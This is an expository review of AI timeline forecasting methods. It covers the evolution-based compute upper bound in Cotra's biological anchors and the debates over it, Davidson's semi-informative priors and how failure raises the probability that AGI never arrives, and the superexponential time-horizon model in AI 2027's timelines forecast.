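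*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* states the two assumptions needed to treat this total as an upper bound: computation is the main bottleneck, and AI labs will not be much less efficient than nature at turning it into intelligence. The same post shows that the estimate depends heavily on where the search starts. Replaying 1,000 generations of 10,000 people would take 10^31 to 10^35 FLOP, while replaying a million generations of a billion mammals would take 10^39 to 10^43. The lower range assumes that developers already have something equivalent to an early human brain, so it is not an upper bound for developers starting from scratch.

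The upper bound applies to whichever available method needs the least compute. If a search like evolution would succeed at 10^41 FLOP, the training requirement cannot be higher than that, even if every other method fails. But any particular method, such as training a large neural network on text, might not succeed with that much compute.

### Karnofsky's soft bound and Kokotajlo's lower one

Holden Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method, though he is not a neutral judge, having co-founded Open Philanthropy, where she wrote the report. The model treats TAI as the product of one enormous run of trial and error, and he thinks developers almost certainly won't build it that way. The model also treats computation as the only serious obstacle, when it may be harder to give an AI enough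 attempts at the right tasks. Unlike a climate model, which is meant to include every major influence on temperature, Cotra's model omits factors that people can already identify and that will almost certainly matter.

He still finds it useful for judging which forecasts are hard to defend. Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take huge amounts of computation to attempt even once. They would also have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He would be "mildly surprised" if TAI had not arrived by then. He normally takes that phrase to mean a probability of 60 to 65%, but here he lowers it to 50% because he thinks the burden of proof is on people who predict something so dramatic.

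| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 to 90% |

His figure for 2100 relies on evolution. He says that by then developers will be able to afford as many computations as all animals in history performed. That overstates Cotra's result a little, since her model gives only about even odds that they could afford the Evolution run this century. He doesn't divide the remaining third of his probability between "after 2100" and "never".

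Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the 2026 timelines update, puts a soft ceiling much lower. He argues that 12 OOMs more computation than the largest runs of 2020, or about 10^35 FLOP, would probably be enough. Cotra gives that amount roughly even odds of being enough, since it is close to her median. Kokotajlo thinks the ceiling matters because it shifts probability down to requirements that developers will actually reach.

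### A world for the worms

In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), Nuño Sempere objected that Cotra had counted only the neurons' computation. Training AlphaGo requires simulating the Go board as well as running the network, and rerunning evolution would likewise require simulating the animals' surroundings. He didn't know how detailed that simulation must be. Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP a second, a supercomputer built to simulate the atmosphere runs at 6 × 10^16, and a whole Earth might need vastly more. He thought most readers should lengthen their timelines by between 0.1% and 10%.

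In her report, Cotra discussed the computation needed to simulate an environment but left it out of her calculation. Text and images take almost no computation to supply, and she believed that game-playing AIs used about as much computation as the games themselves. She expected models to account for most of the computation as they grew, though she wasn't confident that this would hold for rich simulated worlds.

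A commenter on Sempere's post estimated whether a detailed world would fit in the existing compute budget. If the neurons take 10^25 FLOP for each simulated second, adding 4 × 10^24 for the environment barely changes the total on a logarithmic scale. Spread over the Earth's 5 × 10^14 square metres, the environment's share is about 10^10 FLOP a second per square metre, enough to give every 10-by-10-metre square its own high-end graphics card. If every worm needed a graphics card, the total would rise by about 7 orders of magnitude, to around 10^48 FLOP. The commenter doubted that worms mattered that much and thought a card for each human-sized animal would be enough, which fits easily in the budget.

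Sempere replied that animals and weather cross the edges of the squares, so the computers would have to keep exchanging information. Another commenter pointed out that Cotra's projected efficiency gains come from machine learning, and simulated worlds may not become more efficient as quickly. The first commenter eventually accepted that the calculation might not satisfy someone who had put a lot of probability on the evolution figure. He had been treating the figure as a loose upper bound, so he thought an extra six orders of magnitude would make little difference.

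*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft by Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt from a 2023 mentorship programme, is the most systematic attempt to estimate how much computation these objections would add. Running Sempere's Minecraft hardware for a billion simulated years would add about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a computer for atmospheric simulation would add about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible compared with 10^41. But the Minecraft figure covers only one copy of the game, which couldn't hold 10^21 worms. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 20 hours looking for something better, then gave up. They noticed that if they shrank the world and its population enough to make the simulation feasible, they would be guessing how much computation evolution might have needed instead of measuring how much it used. That is a serious problem for the upper bound, which is persuasive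 mainly because evolution really happened.

The blogger Meandering Moose instead estimates the compute needed to simulate everything. Since DNA is what evolves, he sees no reason to count neurons and ignore hearts, guts and the outside world. He multiplies 10^28 atoms per person by 10^10 people, a factor of 10^6 for other life and the environment, and 10^16 seconds, which gives 10^60 FLOP at one FLOP per atom per second. Ahuja and Schmidt call the factor of 10^6 arbitrary and one FLOP per atom far too low, but they also doubt that every atom mattered to the evolution of intelligence. An engineer who wants to select for brains can skip most of the chemistry, so 10^60 is a conservative upper bound for evolution at full detail and a poor estimate of the compute a rerun would need.

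### Counting energy instead of neurons

Ege Erdil avoids the question of which processes count by estimating how much computation the Earth's energy could support. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at the Earth's surface temperature. The planet's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, so the theoretical maximum is about 10^45 erasures a year. Erdil then subtracts 2 to 3 OOMs because one FLOP takes many erasures, 4 to 5 because physical systems use far more energy than the minimum, and 2 to 3 because most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution. He settles on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. His ranges give 10^43 to 10^46 over the same period.

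Ahuja and Schmidt replace the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of real bodies. Converting energy to FLOP at the rate of a human brain gives 6 × 10^40 FLOP, and using the rate of the whole body gives 2 × 10^40. They put these results 4 to 6 OOMs below the Landauer approach, and prefer 2 × 10^40 as the ceiling. They consider even that conservative, because the average animal probably computes less efficiently than a person.

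The conversion rate doesn't seem to explain such a large drop. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP a second on 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, the share of energy Erdil leaves for evolution, about 4 × 10^30 to 4 × 10^31 joules over a billion years, gives 2 × 10^44 to 2 × 10^45 FLOP, close to his own answer. The lower estimates must therefore also count much less energy or change some other assumption, and their agreement with Cotra depends on that choice. The drafters warned that the work was unpolished.

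None of these figures settles Sempere's objection. A computer may need more energy to simulate a process than the process uses, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out, so the Earth's energy budget doesn't limit what a faithful simulation would require. If 2 × 10^40 is correct, it is an upper bound on the computation done by animals' nervous systems. This bound would lower Cotra's figure by 0.7 orders of magnitude, less than the uncertainty in her worm count.

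### The planets where evolution failed

The estimate also assumes that evolution would probably succeed again. Humans could only find themselves on a planet where it succeeded, so one success on Earth is weak evidence about the odds. If evolution on a planet like Earth usually fails, a developer who replayed it once would usually fail too, and the upper bound should be 10^41 FLOP divided by the chance of success. In the economist Robin Hanson's model of expanding alien civilisations, about one planet in 10^20 produces such a civilisation. Dividing by that chance would raise the upper bound to 10^61 FLOP.

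Erdil, who raised this problem, also found a reason why the correction should be much smaller. Suppose evolution has to get through several "hard steps", each of which would normally take far longer than the planet stays habitable. When the available time is short, the chance of completing *N* such steps grows with the *N*th power of that time. With six steps, running evolution ten times as long raises the chance of success a millionfold, whereas running ten separate planets only raises it tenfold. A developer can choose the long run. To make up for odds of one in 10^20, it would have to be about 10^(20/*N*) times as long:

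| Hard steps | Addition to the ceiling |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 OOMs |
| 3 | 6.7 OOMs |
| 6 | 3.3 OOMs |
| 12 | 1.7 OOMs |

Hanson's best guess is about six steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. Erdil concluded that the correction was probably within 6 orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt turn this into a range of 10^41 to 10^47.

There may also be no hard steps that affect the upper bound. In Hanson's model, the hard steps that a planet completes in time tend to be evenly spaced, roughly 300 million years apart on Earth. If the abilities behind general intelligence developed in the last 10 million years, they developed too quickly to include a hard step. Steps before the first neurons, such as the origin of life, don't matter because Cotra's count starts after them. A hard step in the few hundred million years in between, when animals evolved complex nervous systems, would raise the upper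 bound. This reasoning depends heavily on Hanson's model of aliens, which nobody has been able to test.

### Different search, different limit

Another objection is that even if evolution used 10^41 FLOP, that figure isn't an upper bound for neural networks. Jennifer Lin argued in a review of Cotra's report that evolution searched a much larger space of designs than the one researchers used in 2020. Brains have more complicated wiring, with signals running both forwards and backwards, and their structure changes during life. A developer who uses 10^41 FLOP on 2020-style networks could therefore be searching a space that contains no general intelligence. Lin suggested measuring the space of brain designs and calculating how much computation it would take to search, but thought researchers didn't yet know how to specify that space.

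Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in his dialogue criticising the report, in which the Open Philanthropy character asks whether the calculation at least provides a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky answers that this assumes the architecture can work at all. He expected the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He also argues that comparing totals with the evolution figure, which he gives as 10^43, is pointless because people who invent and redesign programs use computation so differently from natural selection.

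Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* rejects the last point. He would understand an objection to 10^43 as a median, but he thinks the figure is relevant as an upper bound because people can use computation "at least as intelligently as evolution did". He also doubts that the exact GPT design would produce TAI, but he considers something not too far from it a strong contender, and there would also be decades of new ideas to draw on.

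A commenter under Karnofsky's reply read Yudkowsky more sympathetically, as saying that evolution and human research are two paths through the space of possible minds, and that the length of one is little evidence about the length of the other. On this reading, Yudkowsky would accept that simulating all of evolution in sufficient detail gives a genuine upper bound. He would add that nobody knows how much detail is sufficient, and that the bound is too large to help forecast dates.

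Yudkowsky's prediction about GPT has held up poorly, since developers have taken descendants of that architecture far beyond GPT-3, though they also used new training methods. But he is still right that evolution's computation is an upper bound on what neural networks require only if a developer whose networks fail can fall back on evolution itself. That fallback would also require computation to simulate an environment, and it might not succeed. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic, thinks evolutionary algorithms are so wasteful that the Evolution hypothesis deserves only 3%, instead of Cotra's 10%.

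### Would 10^60 change anything?

The commenters under Karnofsky's reply also argued about whether the size of the bound matters. A sceptic asked what important claim anyone could base on 10^43 FLOP. One defender asked the sceptic to imagine having no idea whether AI was one year or 1,000 years away, and then learning that in some year $1,000 would buy all the computation of evolution in a few hours. The defender argued that this would surely make you expect AI sooner. The sceptic replied that nobody had learned any such thing. The defender then calculated that 10^43 FLOP would take about a year on a Matrioshka brain, a hypothetical computer that uses the entire output of a star, and saw why the number might seem irrelevant.

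Kokotajlo thought this concession was a mistake. Suppose every country banned AI training runs more than ten times the size of today's largest, and forecasters pushed their dates for human-level AI far into the future. Then someone proves that a run 100 times the size of today's largest would produce it. Nobody will do that run, but forecasters should still bring their dates forward, because if 100 times is enough, ten times may be enough too, or may become enough after a decade of research. An upper bound limits how the probability can be spread below it, even if nobody can reach the bound. Kokotajlo thought at least 90% of the probability should lie below 10^43.

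The sceptic answered that it is easy to make an algorithm ten times more efficient, but close to miraculous to make it 10^10 times more efficient. Programmers who achieve gains that large have usually switched to a different kind of algorithm, so the computation the old one needed is no guide to what the new one needs. A brute-force search at 10^43 would therefore be no more informative about a clever method at 10^30 than a brute-force search at 10^70. The sceptic asked what in the argument would change if Cotra had written 10^60 instead of 10^43.

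Another defender answered by calculating how the choice of bound changes the forecast. Training runs were at about 10^23 FLOP, so a bound of 10^43 leaves 20 OOMs to cover, and each gets 5% if the probability is spread evenly. A bound of 10^60 leaves 37, or roughly 40, and each gets about 2.5%. The chance that the next 4 OOMs will be enough therefore falls from 20% to 10%. He also endorsed the general rule that if a task is possible with 10^43 FLOP and impossible with 10^23, 10^33 is a reasonable first guess at the median. In his experience with traditional problems in computer science, reductions like 10^40 to 10^30 were routine, and the running time of a slow algorithm was often a useful guide to that of a very different one. He said the rule would fail for vastly larger gaps, and that nobody should rely on it alone.

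The sceptic thought the rule was wild. They argued that a weak proof that interstellar travel is possible with fuel *Y* times better than today's wouldn't make it 50% likely that fuel √*Y* times better is enough. Four more OOMs would do almost nothing for brute-force evolution, so any chance of success at that scale must come from neural networks. But neural networks might stop improving, and their prospects have no obvious connection to how much computation evolution used. The defender replied that spreading probability evenly on the logarithmic scale was only a starting point, and that 20% for the next 4 OOMs was still better than most communities' estimates.

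The sceptic has the stronger argument about algorithms, since whether brute force takes 10^60 or 10^43 is very weak evidence about how well neural networks will scale. The defender is right about the arithmetic. A forecaster who starts from an even spread has to stop it somewhere, and the stopping point sets the density everywhere below it. The stopping point matters more now than it did in 2020. At the 10.7x a year that Astral Codex Ten measured, developers have covered about 6 of the OOMs since then without producing TAI. With those removed, the chance of TAI within the next 4 OOMs is 29% if the bound is 10^43 and 13% if it is 10^60.

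Cotra's model is much less sensitive to where the ceiling is, because she gives each hypothesis its own weight instead of spreading probability evenly up to the ceiling. An even spread that put 85% below 10^41 would give each OOM about 5%, so the five OOMs between 2020's runs and the median of her Lifetime hypothesis would get about 25%. She gives that hypothesis 5%. Suppose the Evolution requirement moved from 10^41 to 10^60, which is out of reach this century, and kept its 10% weight. Her forecast for 2100 would fall from 78% to about 73%, because half of that weight currently counts as affordable by then. Her median of 2052 would hardly move, since almost none of the probability before that year comes from Evolution.

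## Semi-informative priors (2021): how failure so far raises the probability of "never"

Cotra's forecast and the arguments about evolution both depend on an estimate of how much computation advanced AI requires. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson instead asks how long people have been trying and failing to build it. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth founded the field of AI, and has since received only yearly updates on the number of researchers, the computation they use, and whether AGI exists yet. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

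Davidson's central estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100, assuming an initial 10% probability that AGI is impossible. Cotra set her 10% by judgement and kept it fixed, whereas Davidson's probability that AGI is impossible rises with each year without AGI.

### Research as a series of trials

The model starts from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's estimate of the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, if all you know is that it has risen on each of *N* days. His answer was (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), as if you had also seen one extra sunrise and one extra failure. If each year of AI research counts as a trial, the 64 failures up to 2020 give a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

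The same rule would have given the people at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting months instead of years would have raised the 91% to 99%.

Davidson keeps the trials but lets the forecaster choose four inputs. Two are the starting year and the definition of a trial. The third is the first-trial probability, written 1/*m*, which is the chance that the first trial succeeds. The last is the number of "virtual successes", *v*, which sets how firmly the forecaster holds that first estimate. After *n* failures:

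chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 ÷ (*m* + *n*/*v*)

If the first-trial probability is 1/100, 100 failures lower the chance of success on the next trial to 1/200 with one virtual success, or to 1/110 with ten. He prefers to set the number of virtual successes, *v*, between 0.5 and 1.

The first-trial probability matters most, and he admits that his evidence for it is weak. He looked at 11 ambitious achievements of science and engineering (median time to completion 75 years), at how rarely a technology transforms society, and at how often mathematicians settle notable conjectures (about 1 in 170 each year). He chose 1/300 for a calendar year, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives his best guess as 4%, which is the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from 1/300.

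A trial can also be a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, or a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. Both were growing quickly, so many such trials would occur before 2036. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computation.

### A tail that lasts a million years

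Under these assumptions, the number of trials until the first success follows a beta-geometric distribution. A simulation draws a success rate from a beta distribution, one of a family of distributions over values between 0 and 1, then runs trials at that rate until one succeeds. The forecaster never learns the rate and can only lower their estimate of it after each failure.

Let S(*n*) be the probability that the first *n* trials all fail. With one virtual success, the first trial fails with probability (*m* − 1)/*m*, the second with probability *m*/(*m* + 1), and so on. Almost everything cancels when these are multiplied together:

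S(*n*) = (*m* − 1) ÷ (*m* − 1 + *n*)

The probability that success comes on exactly the *n*th trial is the drop from S(*n* − 1) to S(*n*), or (*m* − 1) ÷ [(*m* − 2 + *n*)(*m* − 1 + *n*)]. For a first-trial probability of 1/300, the median wait is 299 years, and the distribution has a long tail beyond that.

| Years of effort without AGI | Calendar years, *v* = 1 | Calendar years, *v* = 0.5 | Researcher-years, *v* = 1 |
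|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| 1,200 | 20% | 33% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 12% | 51% |
| 150,000 | 0.2% | 3% | 45% |
| 1.2 million | 0.02% | 1.1% | 41% |

The first column comes from the formula. Davidson's table gives a tenth of these values from 150,000 years onwards, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. The last column assumes that the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant, after which each further 1% increase in total effort takes longer than the last.

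This tail, however long, contains no probability of "never". S(*n*) falls towards zero as *n* grows, so AGI arrives eventually if the trials continue. The average wait can still be infinite. This happens with one virtual success or fewer, because S(*n*) then shrinks too slowly for its sum over all years to be finite. A forecast with an infinite average wait therefore doesn't necessarily allow for "never". But if research stopped for good, or the largest training run stopped growing, the number of trials would be finite, and the value of S(*n*) at the last trial would be the probability of "never".

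A distribution like this also handles upper bounds badly. Davidson gives the example of a forecaster who is sure that AGI needs at least 10^20 FLOP and 90% sure that it needs at most 10^40. If each order of magnitude is one trial, the long tail above 10^40 takes the remaining 10%, and the other 90% is concentrated near the lower bound, making AGI more than 50% likely by 10^23 FLOP. Raising the confidence in the upper bound to 95% lowers the 50% point to about 10^21. He recommends that anyone who trusts such a bound spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. His own version runs up to evolution's 10^41 FLOP, with 20% set aside above it, and gives a 15% to 29% chance of AGI by 2036, depending on spending. He left this version out of his final average.

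### Updating the probability of never

The report adds an extension near the end for the hypothesis that AGI is impossible, meaning that no number of trials would succeed. Davidson's final calculation gives this hypothesis an initial weight of 10% in the central and high forecasts and 20% in the low one. He set these weights by intuition and kept them fairly small because most experts think AGI is feasible and because humans show that general intelligence can exist. But he also raised them a little to account for the view that AGI needs so many independent breakthroughs that a century of effort has almost no chance of success, so some of the probability he gives to "never" covers AGI arriving extremely late.

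If AGI is impossible, *n* failures are certain. If it is possible, they have probability S(*n*). Bayes' theorem then gives:

new probability of never = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × S(*n*))

Here *p* is the initial probability of never. Put another way, the odds in favour of never grow by a factor of 1/S(*n*).

This example assumes *p* = 10%, one virtual success and the 65 failed years from 1957 to 2021. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, S(65) = 299/364, or 82%, and the probability of "never" rises from 10% to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.82), or about 12%. If the first-trial probability is 1/10, S(65) = 9/74, or 12%, and the probability of "never" rises to about 48%.

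Both forecasters saw the same 65 years without AGI. This surprised the second, who had given even odds of success by 1965, but it was roughly what the first expected, given a median wait of three centuries. For the probability of "never" to rise from 10% to 50%, the failures must last 8 × (*m* − 1) years, which is 72 years for the second forecaster and 2,392 for the first. Epoch AI's mistaken 4%, a first-trial probability of 1/25, would have raised the probability of "never" from 10% to 29% after 65 years.

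The starting date matters for the same reason. People have arguably been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and counting every year since then as a full trial would raise the first forecaster's probability of "never" from 12% to 73%. Davidson thinks ancient years should count for much less because technology advanced so slowly. When he weights each year by technological progress, the whole period before 1956 amounts to 139 trials, and the probability of "never" is 16%.

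Davidson first thought that updating these weights was optional, but he gives an example to show that it isn't. Alex thinks a red button is equally likely to be dead or to have a 50% chance of making a sound on each press, so he gives the first press a 25% chance of a sound. If he keeps his 50–50 split after every silent press, he gives each later press 25% too, which implies a 58% chance of a sound within three presses. That contradicts his belief that there is only a 50% chance the button can make a sound at all.

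### What the share does to 2036 and 2100

Davidson tested an initial 20% probability of "impossible", using calendar-year trials and one virtual success. The table below gives his figures for 2036 and for the updated probability of "never". The 2100 columns apply his formula to the same inputs, because he published only combined results for that year.

| First-trial probability | By 2036, no "never" | By 2036, 20% "never" | By 2100, no "never" | By 2100, 20% "never" | Probability of never in 2020 |
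|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 7% | 6% | 21% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 18% | 14% | 23% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.3% | 33% | 23% | 29% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 5.9% | 52% | 17% | 67% |

A higher first-trial probability raises the forecast only up to a point. Beyond that, the added probability of "never" outweighs the gain from thinking AGI is easy. With these inputs, the chance of AGI by 2036 peaks at about 8%, when the first-trial probability is 1/33. Davidson takes the large updates in the bottom rows as a reason to reject first-trial probabilities above 1/20. That is a judgement about what seems plausible, and someone who was that optimistic in 1956 should accept the update.

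When many computation-based trials have already failed, the results resemble those in the lower rows. One of his more aggressive versions gives a 22% chance by 2036 without "never" and 11% with it, because the probability of "never" has risen from 20% to 50%. When he starts counting only at the point where developers could match a brain's computation, there have been few failures, and the probability of "never" rises from 20% to just 22%.

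Davidson's central forecast mixes several kinds of trial, but its probability of never can be calculated. His tables show how much each kind raises an initial 20% probability of never, which is enough to work out its S(*n*). Combining these values with his weights gives a rise from the initial 10% to about 13% by 2020. With no probability on never, his central forecast would have been about 9% by 2036 and 23% by 2100, instead of 8% and 20%. Of the 80% he leaves beyond 2100, only about 13 points are never, and the other 67 are arrival after that date. Cotra's forecast leaves a total of 22% beyond 2100.

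Epoch AI lists both the median and the 90% date of this forecast as later than 2100. The median is probably centuries away, but the forecast has no 90% date because it gives "never" a 13% probability.

Assigning some probability to "never" also delays the median much more in a forecast that spreads its probability over so many years. With calendar-year trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the median is 2383 if "never" is given no probability. Giving "never" an initial probability of 10% moves the median to about 2496, a delay of 113 years, whereas Cotra's 10% delayed her median by three years.

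All of this assumes that the forecaster leaves the first-trial probability unchanged, but Davidson notes that they might not. Someone who gives a field like AI a 25% chance of success in its first century should still do so after setting 20% aside for "impossible", which means raising the first-trial probability from 1/300 to about 1/220. The chance of success by 2036 is then 4.0%, barely below the 4.2% with no probability on "never", and the chance by 2100 is 17% instead of 18%.

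### Patients who never relapse

Medical statisticians use the same formula. After treatment for cancer, some patients relapse and others never will. An ordinary survival model assumes that everyone relapses if they live long enough, while a cure model adds a fraction *c* who don't:

share still free of disease at time *t* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × S(*t*)

S(*t*) now describes only the patients who will eventually relapse. The probability that a patient who is well at time *t* is cured is *c* ÷ (*c* + (1 − *c*) × S(*t*)). This is the same update as for "never", with a cure in place of AGI never arriving. Three healthy years are strong evidence of a cure if relapses usually come within a year, but weak evidence if they often take a decade.

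Estimating *c* is difficult. Suppose that 40% of patients are cured and that half of the others who are still well relapse every two years. After five years, 51% are still well. Now suppose that nobody is cured, but patients differ so much that the curve has a long tail, and the share still well after *t* years is (1 + *t*/2.9)^−0.68. This also gives 51% after five years, and the two curves stay within one percentage point of each other until then. In a trial of 500 patients, chance alone moves such a figure by about two points, so five years of data can't distinguish a 40% cure rate from none. After 20 years the curves are at 40% and 25%. Statisticians therefore need to follow patients until well after relapses have stopped, to see whether the curve is really flat.

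AI forecasters have only one history to learn from, and AGI has not yet occurred in it. Suppose one forecaster gives 10% to "never" and uses a first-trial probability of 1/300, while another gives 0% to "never" and uses 1/340. Their probabilities of no AGI are within 0.6 percentage points of each other in every year up to 2100. The probability of still having no AGI after 10,000 years is 13% for the first and 3% for the second. Evidence of the kind that Davidson allows could not distinguish them within a human lifetime, so the choice between 0% and 10% has to rest on arguments about whether AGI is possible.

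Other technologies could serve as the missing patients, but Davidson's 11 examples all succeeded. They give some evidence of how long success takes, but not of how many equally ambitious projects never succeed. He acknowledges this selection bias and lowers his estimate to account for it. Estimating the "cured" fraction would require a list of ambitions compiled before anyone knew their outcomes. As a test of the method, he suggests using the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter most in the twentieth century.

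### Objections to the trials

Research results build on earlier ones, so research isn't a series of independent attempts with a constant chance of success. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, the year with the highest probability in the model. Davidson accepts this and suggests starting the count later, or treating AGI as a set of separate tasks that researchers must all complete, each with its own series of trials. If the single-task and multi-task versions give AGI the same chance within the first century, requiring two tasks raises the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 raises it to 6.9%. Probability moves from the early decades to later ones, and after about 35 years the yearly chances differ by less than a factor of two.

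With two tasks, the update to "never" also hardly changes. Early failure is a little less surprising, so the probability of "never" rises from 10% to 11.6% instead of 11.9%.

These results assume the forecaster knows only that AGI doesn't exist yet. If the forecaster also knew that AGI required three independent tasks, and that each remained unsolved after 64 years of work, even Laplace's generous rule would put the probability of AGI below 1% by 2036, though still at 22% by 2120.

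Davidson also argues that using another family of distributions would change the 2036 figure by less than a factor of two if the forecaster kept the same views about difficulty and past failure. He calls the argument "not water-tight" and lists several families he hadn't tested, including the log-normal. His argument is reasonable for 2036 but weaker for the far tail, where his switch from one virtual success to half of one raises the probability of 10,000 years without AGI from 3% to 12%.

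Another worry is that the method would give a decent chance to anything people have ever wanted, such as the philosopher's stone. He replies that the inputs would be different. No serious scientific field is trying to turn lead into gold by alchemy, people began trying many centuries ago, and a sensible forecaster would start with a much higher probability that it is impossible.

The most damaging objection is that the method ignores how good AI systems are. If they learned to do half of all office work in a year, the method would count that year as one more failure and raise the probability of never, when it should clearly lower it. Davidson raises a version of this objection himself, noting that money and researchers flow into a field partly because it is making progress, but his model counts only the extra trials. He intended the result as a starting point for forecasters to revise using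 everything the isolated observer couldn't see. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, failure up to 2020 can't justify a probability below 5% for AGI by 2036, but a belief that current systems are far from AGI might.

He made one such revision in the report, lowering his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6% if AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025. It hadn't arrived by then, but AI progressed much more in the five years to that date than he or Cotra had assumed, and the model can't account for that progress.

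## AI 2027 (2025): a growth curve that reaches infinity

Davidson's model does not account for how capable AI systems have become. By early 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had given forecasters a measure of this by publishing a trend in the length of the tasks AI can complete. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Its timelines supplement extends METR's trend until AI can do the work of an AI company's programmers. In nearly half of the simulations, the trend follows a curve that reaches an infinite task length after about four years, so those simulations have a latest possible date for reaching that point, no matter how capable the AI must be.

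### The time-horizon method

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimate when the leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for each of its research engineers on 5% of its computing budget.

The method starts from the time horizon. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds, on average, on 80% of the tasks that take skilled people an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The forecasters choose the horizon a superhuman coder would need, count the doublings it takes to get there from 15 minutes, and estimate how long each doubling will take. They measure task lengths in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.

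| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Current horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Required horizon, median | 10 years | 1.5 months |
| Required horizon, 80% interval | 1 month to 1,200 years | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Time for the next doubling | about 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | about 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Weight on exponential growth | 45% | 50% |
| Weight on superexponential growth | 45% | 40% |
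| Weight on subexponential growth | 10% | 10% |

Lifland thinks an AI that reliably completes six-month tasks in a real company could probably automate large coding projects. He raises the requirement to 10 years on METR's scale because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real work, and because the people who set the human times were not top experts and didn't know the code. Jurkovic points out that those people had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI might outperform humans at many coding tasks much sooner. He calls 10 years "a sensible upper bound", though about 2% of his distribution lies above it.

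Each doubling takes the same time under exponential growth, 10% less time than the one before in the superexponential runs, and 10% more in the subexponential runs. The forecasters' main argument for acceleration is that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They also note that METR's horizons doubled every 3.5 months from 2024, compared with every 7 months since 2019, though the faster figure is based on few data points.

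### Why the doublings fit into a fixed time

Suppose the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes a share *d* less time than the last. The doublings take *T*, *T*(1 − *d*), *T*(1 − *d*)² and so on. The sum of the first *n* is:

time for *n* doublings = *T* × (1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*) ÷ *d*

As *n* grows, (1 − *d*)^*n* shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches *T*/*d* and never exceeds it. With *T* at 4 months and *d* at 10%, the limit is 40 months.

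| Doublings | Each takes 10% less time | All take the same time | Each takes 10% more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 months | 40 months | 64 months |
| 20 | 35 months | 80 months | 19 years |
| 40 | 39 months | 160 months | 148 years |

Forty doublings would turn 15 minutes of work into more than 100 million years of work. Under superexponential growth, all forty take only 13 months longer than the first ten.

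The forecasters' inputs give a slightly later limit. The simulation draws the first doubling time from a log-normal distribution with 80% of its values between 2.5 and 9 months. The median is 4.7 months, a little above the 4.5 in the write-up, so *T*/*d* is 47 months. The next table uses 4.7 months and leaves out the model's other adjustments.

| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Superexponential | Exponential | Subexponential |
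|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.3 | 2.5 years | 3.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 3.2 years | 6.4 years | 15 years |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 3.6 years | 9.2 years | 32 years |
| 1 million years | 32.9 | 3.8 years | 13 years | 87 years |
| Infinite | no limit | 4.0 years | never | never |

Moving from the bottom to the top of Lifland's interval adds about 14 months in the superexponential runs, 5.5 years in the exponential runs and 26 years in the subexponential runs. The two forecasters' medians differ by a factor of about 80, which changes the result by 8 months under superexponential growth and 30 months under exponential growth.

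The last row matters most for the probability of never. On the superexponential curve, even an infinite requirement is met at a finite date, less than nine months after a 10-year requirement. If a modeller assigned 10% to "no horizon is long enough", that 10% would fall in year four in these runs, not at never.

Lifland wrote that he would ideally have given the requirement a fatter right tail than a log-normal, but he expected that "once we're getting into the years" growth would probably be superexponential anyway, so the tail would matter less. Growth is superexponential in only 45% of his runs. In the other 55%, a fatter tail would have produced later dates.

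The limit depends only on *T* and *d*. With a first doubling of 9 months and *d* at 10%, it is 7.5 years. Lowering *d* to 5% doubles the limit to 15 years, and lowering it to 1% raises it to 75 years. The April version fixed *d* at 10% in every run, so the only uncertainty about the latest date came from the doubling time.

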